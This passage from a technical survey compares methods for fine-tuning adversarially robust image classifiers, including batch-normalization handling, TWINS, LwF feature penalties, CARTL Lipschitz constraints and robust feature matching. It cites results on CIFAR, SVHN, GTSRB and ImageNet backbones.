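Liu and colleagues tested linear probing on a robust ImageNet ResNet-50, freezing the weights and training the head on clean images but letting the batch-normalization statistics update. The model reached 92.11% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 0.67% under PGD-10 at 8/255. On Caltech-256, the figures were 81.41% and 21.01%. Anyone who leaves the statistics updating by accident would believe the backbone was frozen. The experiment does not show how much of the loss came from the statistics, because it lacks a matching run with the source values, and even a completely frozen ImageNet backbone can be unstable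 on enlarged CIFAR images.

### How new statistics could amplify a perturbation

In evaluation mode, the stored mean cancels when one compares a perturbed value with the original:

$$\mathrm{BN}(x+\delta)-\mathrm{BN}(x)=\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}$$

Suppose γ is 1 and a perturbation shifts an activation by 0.1. With a stored standard deviation of 0.5, the shift becomes 0.2 after normalization. If the new images vary less in this channel and fine-tuning re-estimates the standard deviation as 0.25, the same shift becomes 0.4, so later layers receive twice the perturbation even though no weight has changed.

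This mechanism is possible but not established. The useful differences between images double along with the perturbation, so predictions would not change if every channel grew equally and the rest of the network scaled with them. Harm would have to come from something that does not scale, such as the biases of later layers, or from some channels growing more than others. Images that vary more than the source data can have the opposite effect, because they produce a larger standard deviation and therefore a smaller shift.

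Other explanations are possible. A new stored mean can move activations across the threshold of the next nonlinear function, as a changed bias can. The source statistics also describe the perturbed images used in adversarial training, and clean fine-tuning replaces them with statistics of unmodified images. Comparing each channel's stored standard deviation before and after fine-tuning would at least show whether the amplification in the example occurs.

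### What to freeze during clean fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the last blocks of robust networks on clean images. In separate tests, they compared keeping the source statistics of the normalization layers in the frozen part with updating them, and training the affine parameters of those in the retrained part with keeping the original ones. The targets were CIFAR-10, SVHN and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under PGD-100 at 8/255.

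| Transfer (blocks retrained) | Nothing extra frozen | Retrained part's affine parameters frozen | Frozen part's source statistics kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 (8) | 91.17 / 14.36 | 90.70 / 17.41 | 90.86 / 14.89 | 90.84 / 18.54 |
| CIFAR-10 to GTSRB (6) | 93.02 / 30.22 | 92.13 / 32.22 | 89.29 / 32.22 | 88.94 / 34.53 |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN (6) | 95.29 / 3.88 | 95.16 / 4.90 | 95.24 / 9.22 | 94.86 / 11.52 |
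| CIFAR-10 to SVHN (5) | 93.47 / 4.71 | 93.41 / 5.64 | 92.92 / 12.45 | 92.10 / 14.16 |

On SVHN with six blocks retrained, keeping the source statistics raised robust accuracy from 3.88% to 9.22%, and freezing the affine parameters as well raised it to 11.52%. Together, the two changes lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point. Retraining five blocks without either change gave 93.47% clean and 4.71% robust accuracy, both lower than retraining six blocks with both changes.

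The source statistics were less helpful on the traffic signs, where keeping them lowered clean accuracy from 93.02% to 89.29% and raised robust accuracy by only two points. Freezing the affine parameters alone produced the same robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. In the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the source statistics made almost no difference on their own, perhaps because the two datasets contain similar photographs and have similar statistics.

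Across the table, freezing the affine parameters raised robust accuracy by 0.9 to 3.7 points and never lowered clean accuracy by a full point, so it is a sensible default. The effect of keeping the source statistics varied much more, so it is worth testing on each new dataset. The evidence is limited, because the backbones were trained on small images and the table has one figure per setting with no measure of variation between runs. Repeating the test on a robust ImageNet backbone would show whether gains of this size are typical.

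Chen and colleagues also tried keeping the source statistics in the retrained layers, but the model then had difficulty converging. A likely reason is that retraining changes the weights before each normalization layer, so the stored means and variances no longer match its inputs. A high learning rate may have made this worse, since their fine-tuning settings were similar to those used to train the source model, which started at a learning rate of 0.1.

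For clean fine-tuning with partly frozen layers, these results suggest the following setup:

1. Turn off gradients for the affine parameters of every batch-normalization layer.
2. Keep the batch-normalization layers of the frozen part in evaluation mode throughout training.
3. Leave those of the retrained part in training mode, so that their statistics follow the changing weights.
4. Repeat the run with the frozen part's statistics updating, and compare clean and robust accuracy on validation images. On a dataset like GTSRB, the updated statistics may be the better choice.

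### How TWINS trains with two sets of statistics

TWINS, short for two-wing normalization, keeps the source statistics in use while the whole network is retrained. It requires adversarial fine-tuning, so it is no help to someone who wants to train on clean images only. Liu and colleagues developed it after finding that penalties on feature changes did little for adversarial fine-tuning. Training works as follows:

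1. Make two networks from the robust backbone. They share their weights but normalize differently. The frozen network always uses the source statistics, while the adaptive network uses those of the current batch and updates its stored values.
2. Take a batch of 128 images and generate adversarial examples by attacking the adaptive network with PGD-10 at 8/255.
3. Send half of the adversarial examples through the adaptive network and the other half through the frozen network.
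4. Add the two losses and use the combined gradient to update the shared weights.
5. After training, discard the frozen network and make predictions with the adaptive one.

With f_a for the adaptive network, f_s for the one with source statistics and x̃ for an adversarial example, the loss for a batch of B images is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B/2}L\big(f_a(\tilde x_i),y_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{i=B/2+1}^{B}L\big(f_s(\tilde x_i),y_i\big)$$

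The first sum lets the network adapt to the new images, which may be why TWINS avoids the convergence problem that Chen and colleagues encountered. The second sum is smaller when the weights still classify correctly under the source statistics. The weight update passes each adversarial example through only one of the networks, so TWINS takes about as much time and memory as ordinary adversarial fine-tuning.

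Earlier methods also used two sets of normalization layers, but they assigned one to clean images and the other to adversarial examples. Both networks in TWINS train on adversarial examples but differ in where their normalization statistics come from.

### Why fixed statistics change the gradients

Fixed statistics also affect how fast the weights move. Let w be the weights of one unit and h_i its input for image i. With batch statistics, leaving out the tiny constant, the normalized output is

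$$z_i(w)=\frac{w\cdot h_i-\mathrm{mean}_k(w\cdot h_k)}{\mathrm{std}_k(w\cdot h_k)}$$

Multiplying w by a positive number a multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by a, so the output stays the same. The loss therefore satisfies L(aw) = L(w). Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives a∇L(aw) = ∇L(w). If u = w/‖w‖ is the vector of length 1 that points in the same direction as w, then substituting u for w and ‖w‖ for a gives

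$$\|\nabla L(w)\|=\frac{\|\nabla L(u)\|}{\|w\|}$$

Halving the weights doubles the gradient, even though the network computes the same function. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step, so it makes the gradient grow. The random variation of the gradient between batches grows by the same factor, so the larger steps are also noisier.

With a fixed source mean μ_s and standard deviation σ_s, the output is (w·h_i − μ_s)/σ_s, and the chain rule gives

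$$\nabla_w L=\sum_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{h_i}{\sigma_s}$$

The gradient no longer contains the factor 1/‖w‖ because σ_s does not shrink with the weights. Halving w now changes the output, and the gradient grows only if the loss becomes more sensitive to that output. The automatic inverse relationship between gradient size and weight size is therefore gone, but the gradient still depends on w through ∂L/∂z_i. Liu and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the two sizes are no longer correlated.

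Over 60 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256, TWINS had substantially larger gradients than ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, with about the same or lower relative variation. Its weights also moved away from their starting values faster. The tuned learning rate for TWINS was three times higher on CIFAR-10, which may explain part of the difference there, but the rates were equal on the other two datasets.

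Steadier gradients late in training may also explain why TWINS overfitted less. Its robust accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100 between the best epoch and the last, compared with 2.4 and 2.9 for ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. Evidently, larger changes to the weights do not always cause a greater loss of robustness when training uses adversarial examples.

### How much TWINS improves accuracy

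The main results use a robust ImageNet ResNet-50 trained at 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The last column adds a one-epoch warm-up before training that updates the frozen network's statistics on adversarial examples of the new images.

| Dataset | Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning | TWINS | TWINS with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.77 / 48.46 | 91.24 / 49.81 | 91.95 / 49.02 |
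| CIFAR-100 | 69.48 / 23.47 | 70.72 / 26.73 | 72.12 / 25.72 |
| Caltech-256 | 75.90 / 43.85 | 76.86 / 43.69 | 77.35 / 43.92 |
| CUB-200 | 65.74 / 22.82 | 68.09 / 22.33 | 67.64 / 23.58 |
| Stanford Dogs | 60.09 / 12.30 | 64.98 / 14.37 | 66.12 / 13.80 |

TWINS without the warm-up raised clean accuracy by an average of 2.18 points and robust accuracy by 1.21 points. Clean accuracy rose on every dataset, but robust accuracy fell by 0.16 points on Caltech-256 and 0.49 points on CUB-200. Liu and colleagues also combined TWINS with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images. Compared with TRADES alone, the combination raised clean accuracy by an average of 1.46 points and robust accuracy by 0.69 points, though robust accuracy fell by 1.62 points on Caltech-256.

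TWINS's largest gain in robust accuracy, 3.26 points on CIFAR-100, depends on a weak baseline. That comparison uses a weight decay of 0.0001 for both methods, the worst of four values for ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. At 0.001, both methods had 26.69% robust accuracy, and TWINS was ahead only in clean accuracy, 70.74% to 67.92%. With backbones trained at perturbation sizes of 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255, TWINS's robust gain on CIFAR-100 was about one point.

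Averaged over three runs, the gain in robust accuracy shrinks to about half a point, but the gain in clean accuracy is 2.7 points and appears on all five datasets. Results were similar on DTD, a set of texture photographs that look very different from ImageNet, with gains of 1.4 points clean and 0.4 robust.

*AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) compared TWINS with TRADES-style adversarial fine-tuning on six datasets, with three runs per method. On average, TWINS improved clean accuracy by 2.3 points and robust accuracy by 0.5 with a ResNet-50, and by 3.0 and 0.6 with a ResNet-18. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was higher in all twelve comparisons, but in four the difference was about a tenth of a point or less. Xu and colleagues used the test images to choose each model's best epoch, so the absolute accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

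These results make TWINS worth trying for someone who has already decided on adversarial fine-tuning and uses a network with batch normalization. It should add two or three points of clean accuracy, and perhaps half a point of robust accuracy, with almost no extra computation per run. Tuning takes more computation, because λ has to be chosen along with the learning rate and weight decay. Xu and colleagues criticize TWINS for being sensitive to these hyperparameters. Their method trains the backbone on adversarial examples and sends clean images through a temporary LoRA branch. With the ResNet-50, it averaged 1.2 points more robust accuracy than TWINS and 0.2 points less clean accuracy.

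### Whether the source statistics are essential to TWINS

Liu and colleagues replaced the frozen network's source statistics with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1. Clean and robust accuracy both fell, and they conclude that the source statistics carry information about robustness. But this version still beat ordinary adversarial fine-tuning on some measures for CIFAR-100 and Stanford Dogs, so part of the benefit comes from keeping the statistics fixed, even at values that don't come from the source data.

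The warm-up results further weaken the case for using the source values. With m = 0.1, one epoch replaces nearly all of the source statistics with those of the new images. TWINS with warm-up still improved on ordinary adversarial fine-tuning by an average of 2.8 points in clean accuracy and 1.0 in robust accuracy. Its robust gain was almost as large as the original version's, and its clean gain was slightly larger. The frozen network apparently needs fixed statistics that suit the backbone's weights, but these may not have to come from the source data. Means of 0 and standard deviations of 1 are a harsh test because they fit neither dataset.

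The weight λ on the frozen network's loss matters little between 0.1 and 3, where robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 48.5% to 49.8%. At λ = 10, both clean and robust accuracy dropped to 10%, the level of random guessing. This is consistent with the convergence trouble that Chen and colleagues had when retrained layers used only source statistics, but multiplying the loss by 10 also makes the weight updates larger, which could also explain the drop.

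Another option is to estimate the new statistics more accurately. *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) applies Stein shrinkage, which pulls many noisy estimates toward a common value and can reduce their total error. Under adversarial attack, this gave more stable batch statistics and better robustness. It might also help retrained layers when downstream batches are small, but the reported gains do not come from fine-tuning a robust backbone.

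### What carries over to transformers

Most vision transformers use layer normalization, which computes a mean and variance across the numbers within each token. The calculation is the same during training and testing and does not involve other images, so there are no running statistics to preserve or overwrite. Evaluation mode therefore does not affect layer normalization, but the advice about using it still applies to dropout.

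The remaining parameters, scale and shift, can be frozen or trained. ViT-B has only about 38,000 of them, and *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) proposes a method that alternates between training them and training the head. It calls this a robust tuning framework, but the method is meant to handle differences between datasets, not adversarial attacks. Training so few parameters does not guarantee adversarial robustness, as the clean bias tuning results showed. Freezing the layer-normalization parameters is not enough either, since clean LoRA leaves them unchanged and can still lose almost all of the backbone's robustness.

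TWINS cannot be applied directly to a transformer, because layer normalization has no stored statistics for the frozen network to use. It would first be necessary to measure averages on the source images and normalize with those. Liu and colleagues expect their argument about gradients to hold for layer normalization but leave the extension to future work. The argument is probably weaker in a standard vision transformer, where each block adds its output to a running total before the next normalization. Halving one block's weights changes its share of that total, which changes the normalized output.

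Hua and colleagues list an average accuracy of 36.41% for TWINS under PGD-10 on five datasets, compared with 40.04% for ordinary adversarial fine-tuning of their Swin transformer. The TWINS figures come from a ResNet-50, so the gap may reflect the backbone more than the method.

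## Penalties and constraints on the retrained layers

Clean fine-tuning damages a robust backbone because its loss has no term for stability. A penalty adds such a term, which usually grows as the network moves away from the original backbone. A constraint limits how much the retrained layers can amplify differences between inputs. The best-known penalty, learning without forgetting (LwF), can improve on a frozen backbone, but retraining only the last few blocks gave a better trade-off in the only direct comparison. Adding a constraint to those blocks raised robust accuracy by up to 11 points, but the usual explanation for that gain is doubtful and the evidence comes from a single attack.

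### The LwF penalty and its recipe

Li and Hoiem designed LwF to let a network learn a new task without losing an old one, and their version compares the networks' outputs. Shafahi and colleagues compare features instead, because their earlier experiments had traced robustness to the features. If g₀ is the original backbone, g is the copy in training and W is the new head, the loss for an image x with label y is

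$$L(W g(x),\,y)\;+\;\lambda\,\left\|g(x)-g_0(x)\right\|_2$$

With λ = 0 this is ordinary full fine-tuning. A very large λ holds the features in place, so the result approaches linear probing. The recipe has four steps:

1. Run every downstream training image through the original backbone once and store its features. For 50,000 images and a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, this takes about 400 MB.
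2. Turn off data augmentation, because the stored features belong to the unmodified images. Shafahi and colleagues checked whether they could use the same features for augmented images, but augmentation moved the features by an average distance of about 5.5, which they considered too far.
3. Train only the head for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, with 128 images per step.
4. Train all the weights with the penalty for the other 10,000 steps, but leave the batch-normalization parameters alone.

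The paper gives two learning rates, 0.001 in the main text and 0.01 in an appendix, so this setting needs its own search. Shafahi and colleagues released their training script, which transfers a robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10 by default. Someone who wants augmentation can compute g₀(x) at every step instead of storing it. This adds one forward pass per step, or roughly a third more computation.

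The table shows how λ affects transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and from one random half of the CIFAR-100 classes to the other half. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255.

| λ | CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | Half of CIFAR-100 to the other half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07 / 0.61 | – |
| 0.001 | 86.15 / 4.70 | 73.30 / 1.92 |
| 0.0025 | 81.90 / 15.42 | – |
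| 0.005 | 79.35 / 17.61 | 66.96 / 10.52 |
| 0.01 | 77.73 / 17.55 | 63.32 / 15.68 |
| 0.1 | 73.39 / 18.62 | 55.14 / 17.26 |
| Frozen backbone | 72.05 / 17.70 | 58.48 / 15.86 |

At the best settings, the penalty raises clean accuracy by 7.3 points on CIFAR-10 (λ = 0.005) and by 4.8 points on the other half of CIFAR-100 (λ = 0.01), with almost no loss of robustness. The useful range of λ is narrow. On CIFAR-10, lowering λ from 0.005 to 0.001 raises clean accuracy by another 6.8 points but lowers robust accuracy by 12.9 points. At λ = 0.1, clean accuracy on the CIFAR-100 classes falls below that of the frozen backbone, probably because only the frozen run used augmentation.

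Shafahi and colleagues also used the penalty when fine-tuning an adversarially trained network on clean versions of its own training images. On CIFAR-100 with λ = 0.0001, clean accuracy rose from 59.87% to 61.38%, and robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 22.76% to 23.95%. Under PGD with the CW loss, robust accuracy rose by only 0.24 points, less than the standard error, so the apparent gain in robustness depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, the same λ raised clean accuracy by 0.56 points and robust accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

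### Why matching clean features is not enough

The penalty compares the two backbones on clean images only. How far a perturbation δ can move the new features depends on three distances:

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\;\le\;\|g(x+\delta)-g_0(x+\delta)\|+\|g_0(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\|+\|g_0(x)-g(x)\|$$

The middle term is how much the perturbation changes the original backbone's output, which adversarial training has made small. The LwF penalty reduces the last term. The loss does not limit the first term, the gap between the two backbones on the perturbed image.

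Suppose every clean image has two pixels of equal value, a = b, and the original backbone computes their average, (a + b)/2. Fine-tuning could turn this into (a + b)/2 + 10(a − b). The two functions agree on every clean image, so the penalty is zero. But if an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.03, raising a and lowering b moves the new feature by 0.6, while no attack can move the original feature by more than 0.03.

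Fine-tuning is unlikely to find exactly this function, because the extra term does not reduce the clean loss. A fragile pattern helps with classification only if it changes the features of clean images, and the penalty discourages such changes. This is probably why LwF preserves robustness at all. However, this protection is indirect and weakens as λ falls and the features can change more.

One can measure the unprotected term after training by running PGD to maximize the distance between g(x + δ) and g₀(x + δ) on validation images. Including the term in the training loss would constrain it too, but would require generating adversarial examples at every step.

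### Why λ has to be tuned for each backbone

If every feature of a backbone were ten times larger, a head with weights ten times smaller would give the same class scores and the same classification loss. But the distance in the penalty would be ten times larger, so λ would have to be ten times smaller to have the same effect, or 100 times smaller if the distance is squared. Some implementations average over the features instead of adding them up, which also changes the right λ.

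Dividing the distance by the average length of the original features removes the dependence on scale:

$$\lambda'\;\frac{\|g(x)-g_0(x)\|_2}{\text{average of }\|g_0(x)\|_2\text{ over the training images}}$$

This makes λ′ a better starting point for another backbone, but the best value still depends on the task. In the table above, λ = 0.005 kept nearly all of the frozen backbone's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lost a third of it on the other half of CIFAR-100. When the dataset stayed the same, one hundredth of that λ was enough.

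The gradients may explain this. With an unsquared distance, the penalty pulls each image's features back with a fixed force λ, however far they have moved. The classification loss pulls them away with a force that shrinks as the model becomes more confident of the right class. If each image's features could move independently, they would stay in place until the force from the classification loss exceeded λ. This holds only roughly, because all images share the same weights, but it fits the results. When a network already classifies most of its training images well, the classification loss pulls only weakly on the features, so a small λ can hold them.

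A sensible search therefore starts with one value of λ large enough that clean accuracy is close to that of linear probing, and another small enough that robust accuracy collapses. The useful values lie between them. Because robust accuracy can drop steeply, changing λ by a factor of two or three at each step is safer than changing it by a factor of ten.

### Why later experiments found LwF less useful

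Chen and colleagues reran LwF on the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 with their own robust network. Each cell again gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

| λ | Original experiment, PGD-20 | Rerun, PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.39 / 18.62 | 74.87 / 17.59 |
| 0.01 | 77.73 / 17.55 | 81.45 / 16.67 |
| 0.005 | 79.35 / 17.61 | 84.86 / 8.59 |
| 0.001 | 86.15 / 4.70 | 89.87 / 0.22 |

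The two experiments give nearly the same results at λ = 0.1, where the features can hardly move. This suggests that the two backbones were about equally robust and that the extra attack steps made little difference. With weaker penalties, the rerun gained more clean accuracy and lost more robustness, so its features probably moved further. A higher learning rate, longer training, or a difference in the scale of the features could explain this.

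Chen and colleagues got 86.92% clean and 25.38% robust accuracy from plain retraining of the last six blocks. LwF was far less robust even in the original experiment, where the closest result was 86.15% clean and 4.70% robust accuracy under a weaker attack. So LwF does worse on this transfer regardless of how well Chen and colleagues tuned their rerun. Plain retraining is probably more robust because the frozen early blocks respond to perturbed images exactly as they did before, while LwF lets those blocks change and constrains only their combined effect on clean images.

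LwF also had the lowest robust accuracy in four other transfers, to house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and the lowest clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 subsets with 50%, 20% and 10% of the images. These results are weaker evidence because Chen and colleagues kept λ at 0.1, the value that gave the best robustness in the first transfer. On SVHN, this λ gave 85.90% clean accuracy with a CIFAR-100 backbone and 94.32% with a smaller CIFAR-10 backbone, so it may have been too strong for the CIFAR-100 backbone and too weak for the CIFAR-10 one.

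Liu and colleagues tested the penalty while adversarially fine-tuning a robust ImageNet ResNet-50. They compared the two backbones' features on adversarial examples, which the clean version of the penalty leaves out. The penalty improved neither clean nor robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Caltech-256, it raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

They tried a second approach in the same experiment, which keeps training on selected source images alongside the new ones:

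$$\sum_{\text{new images}}L\big(W g(\tilde x),y\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{\text{source images}}L\big(W_s\, g(\tilde x),y\big)$$

Here x̃ is an adversarial example and W_s is a separate head for the source classes. This trains the backbone to stay robust on ImageNet, but it requires the source data and an attack on every source image in the batch. It did no better than LwF on either dataset.

Liu and colleagues suggest that both terms may be too strong and interfere with learning. That cannot be the whole explanation, because they searched values of the LwF λ down to 0.00001, and a small enough λ amounts to ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. The selected LwF runs also used a weight decay of 0.0001, while the baselines used 0.001. On CIFAR-10, this lower weight decay alone reduced the baseline's robust accuracy from 48.46% to 44.67%. The experiment therefore gives no reason to add LwF to adversarial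 fine-tuning, but it is only weak evidence that the penalty does harm.

The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because each compared LwF with a different alternative:

| Study | Training images | Backbone | Alternative | Result for LwF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Clean | CIFAR-100 Wide-ResNet | Frozen backbone | Higher clean accuracy, similar robustness |
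| Chen and colleagues | Clean | CIFAR-100 Wide-ResNet | Retraining the last blocks | Much lower robustness at similar clean accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues | Adversarial | ImageNet ResNet-50 | Adversarial full fine-tuning | No clear gain |

With clean images, LwF improves on linear probing but is a poor substitute for freezing the early blocks. With adversarial examples, the main loss already rewards stability, so the LwF penalty adds less. None of the three studies tried combining the two clean-image approaches by freezing the early blocks and applying LwF only to the last few retrained blocks.

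### How CARTL limits amplification

CARTL, a method by Chen and colleagues, makes the early blocks more stable while training the source model, then freezes them. During clean fine-tuning, it limits how much the retrained layers can amplify any remaining instability.

The first step, feature distance minimization, adds a term to adversarial training on the source dataset:

$$L_{\text{adversarial}}+\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt d}\sum\left\|h(x)-h(\tilde x)\right\|_2$$

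Here h(x) is the output of the part that will later be frozen, x̃ is the adversarial version of x, and d is the number of values in h(x). Unlike LwF, this penalty compares a clean image with a perturbed one, so it directly penalizes how far an attack can move the features. Whoever trains the source model must decide in advance where the frozen part will end.

The second step, non-expansive fine-tuning, uses the Lipschitz constant. For a linear layer, this is the spectral norm σ(W) of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen any input. CARTL rescales the weights of each retrained layer to

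$$W_*=\beta\,\frac{W}{\sigma(W)}$$

with β no greater than 1. Estimating σ(W) takes little computation. The method keeps a vector for each layer, multiplies it by W and its transpose at each training step, and rescales it to length 1. Over many steps, the vector turns toward the direction that W lengthens most.

In a chain of layers, the constants multiply. If three layers have spectral norms of 2, 1.5 and 3, they can enlarge a difference by up to 9 times, so a feature movement of 0.2 could grow to 1.8. Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm lowers the limit from 9 to 1, so the movement can be no more than 0.2. With β = 0.4, the limit is 0.4³ = 0.064, which allows a movement of at most about 0.013. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, never enlarges a difference, so it doesn't affect the calculation.

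Residual networks need another change, because each block adds its result to its input. If a block's layers have a combined Lipschitz constant of 0.16, the sum can have a constant of 1.16. CARTL averages the input and the result instead, which halves the constant to 0.58.

Shrinking a network's Lipschitz constant does not by itself make it robust, because it also shrinks the margins between classes. Any benefit must come from training under the limit. Suppose a layer triples a fragile pattern and leaves a useful one unchanged. Dividing the layer's weights by their spectral norm of 3 returns the fragile pattern to its original size but cuts the useful one to a third. When this division is applied during training, strengthening one pattern weakens the others, so the network gains less from relying on a single amplified pattern.

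The ablation covers the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD-100 at 8/255. The constrained runs in the last row used β = 0.4.

| Source training | Fine-tuning | Last 4 blocks | Last 6 blocks | Last 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Plain | 83.22 / 25.23 | 86.92 / 25.38 | 90.82 / 18.54 |
| Adversarial | Constrained | 83.72 / 26.29 | 86.87 / 27.95 | 90.92 / 29.97 |
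| Adversarial with feature distance term | Constrained | 85.51 / 28.47 | 87.79 / 30.94 | 91.30 / 29.34 |

With eight retrained blocks, the constraint alone raised robust accuracy from 18.54% to 29.97% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Its effect was much smaller with four blocks, where fewer layers can amplify a perturbation. The feature distance term added two to three points of robust accuracy with four or six blocks but lowered it by 0.6 points with eight. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller frozen part, which has less influence on the final result. They did not test the term with plain fine-tuning, so its effect without the constraint is unknown.

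Full CARTL also improved robustness in the other four transfers, all with six retrained blocks:

| Transfer | LwF, λ = 0.1 | Plain fine-tuning | CARTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to SVHN | 85.90 / 6.67 | 92.83 / 17.64 | 93.96 / 22.21 |
| CIFAR-100 to GTSRB | 70.34 / 15.85 | 80.40 / 30.25 | 83.07 / 47.34 |
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 94.32 / 4.68 | 94.86 / 11.52 | 94.76 / 21.65 |
| GTSRB to SVHN | 81.80 / 1.08 | 93.91 / 6.08 | 94.07 / 15.26 |

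The paper's headline improvement of about 28 points is over LwF at about 90% clean accuracy, where LwF has almost no robustness left. Over plain fine-tuning, the gain is about 11 points in that transfer and 5 to 17 points in these four. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, CARTL was only slightly more robust than plain fine-tuning.

### Whether the Lipschitz constant explains the gain

Batch normalization complicates the explanation because normalizing with batch statistics cancels any rescaling of the weights just before it. This applies to CARTL, whose retrained layers update their running statistics, so normalization enlarges the perturbation again by as much as the constraint shrank it. Chen and colleagues give rules for linear layers, convolutions and residual sums but not for batch normalization, and they leave it out when estimating that β = 0.4 reduces the constants to about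 0.16.

The rescaling still has an effect in two places. In a standard Wide-ResNet block, the first convolution's output goes into batch normalization, but the second's is added to the shortcut first. Scaling down the second convolution therefore shrinks its contribution relative to the block's input, which might work somewhat like retraining fewer blocks. The other place is the head, which has no normalization after it. Limiting the head's weights keeps the class scores close together, so the loss stays high and training continues to push the classes apart in the features. Either effect could improve robustness without giving the network a small Lipschitz constant.

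The results for different values of β also raise doubts. With eight blocks and the feature distance term, robust accuracy was 17.62% at β = 1, 21.60% at 0.6 and 29.34% at 0.4. At β = 1, where each layer should already be non-expansive, the result was no better than the 18.54% from plain fine-tuning. Part of the reason may be that CARTL flattens a convolution's filters into a matrix and uses that matrix's spectral norm. A 3 × 3 convolution applies the matrix to overlapping patches, and each input value can appear in nine of them, so the convolution can enlarge the difference between two inputs by up to three times the matrix's spectral norm. The guaranteed limit per layer is therefore 3 at β = 1 and 1.2 at β = 0.4.

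A direct test would merge each batch-normalization layer into the convolution before it, using the stored statistics, and compute the spectral norms of the merged layers. If these norms are no smaller than after plain fine-tuning, the Lipschitz explanation fails. Constraining only the head in one run and only the convolutions in another would show where the gain comes from.

The 11-point gain also needs checking because Chen and colleagues report only PGD-100, with no CW loss or AutoAttack. AutoAttack can lower one method's robust accuracy much more than another's, as it did on Stanford Dogs, so the gain might not hold. However, small class scores make a saturated softmax less likely, so if saturation has inflated either result, it is more likely to be the plain fine-tuning result, which would understate the gain.

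Downloadable robust backbones were usually trained without a feature distance term. The ablation suggests that this matters little when retraining many blocks, since the constraint worked slightly better without the term at eight blocks. With four or six blocks, the expected loss is two or three points of robust accuracy. Using PGD to measure how far each block's output moves on the new images could help in choosing a stable place to end the frozen part. β also needs tuning, preferably including values below 0.4, because robustness was still rising at the smallest value tested.

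### Penalizing distance from the original weights

A simpler penalty adds λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ₀ is the backbone's original weights. It needs no stored features and allows data augmentation. If λ is large enough, the weights barely change and the backbone keeps its robustness.

This penalty treats all weights alike, although Zhu and colleagues' layer scores showed that a change of the same relative size can do little harm in one layer and destroy almost all robustness in another. Batch normalization also makes distance from the starting weights misleading, because doubling the weights just before it moves them a long way without changing the network's function. Distance is an even poorer guide to robustness loss in adversarial fine-tuning, where TWINS moved the weights further than the ordinary method did without losing robustness on average.

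### Matching the features of a robust teacher

LwF starts from the robust weights and tries not to lose what they contain. A stricter test of feature matching is to start from random weights. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, trained a new network, the student, to reproduce the features of an adversarially trained teacher on clean images of the same task. Their loss is

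$$\lambda\,L(\text{student's prediction},y)+D\big(g_{\text{student}}(x),\,g_{\text{teacher}}(x)\big)$$

so a smaller λ means closer matching, the reverse of LwF. For CIFAR-10, D is based on cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two feature vectors and ignores their lengths. That also removes part of the scale problem in choosing λ. With one budget, every λ from 0.00005 to 0.01 gave similar robust accuracy.

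A ResNet-50 student with a smaller ResNet-18 teacher reached 80.32% clean and 48.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Adversarial training of the same ResNet-50 reached 85.50% clean and 48.38% robust accuracy. The student trained in 32 minutes, not counting the teacher's training, instead of about 30 hours, but much of that difference comes from lower numerical precision and fewer epochs. A faster form of adversarial training with the same speed improvements took 193 minutes and reached 83.73% clean and 50.47% robust accuracy.

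Matching class probabilities worked much worse than matching features. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, a ResNet-50 that learned from a ResNet-18 teacher's softened probabilities had 2.83% robust accuracy, compared with 46.18% for feature matching. The probability-matched model had looked more robust until Vaishnavi and colleagues attacked it with the same softening used in training. This result supports Shafahi and colleagues' decision to apply LwF to the features.

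Matching clean features can therefore transfer far more robustness than the gap in the penalty might suggest. It probably helps that the teacher's features already suit the classes, so matching them also helps classification, whereas training on a new task moves the features away from the teacher's. It probably also helps that the matching term dominates the loss. But the method doesn't always work. With a ResNet-50 teacher and an ℓ2 budget of 1, robust accuracy was 47.54% for a ResNet-50 student, 40.56% for a ResNet-18 and 23.74% for a VGG11, an older and simpler network. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with a simpler teacher fell 16 points short of adversarial training in robust accuracy and 7 points short in clean accuracy.

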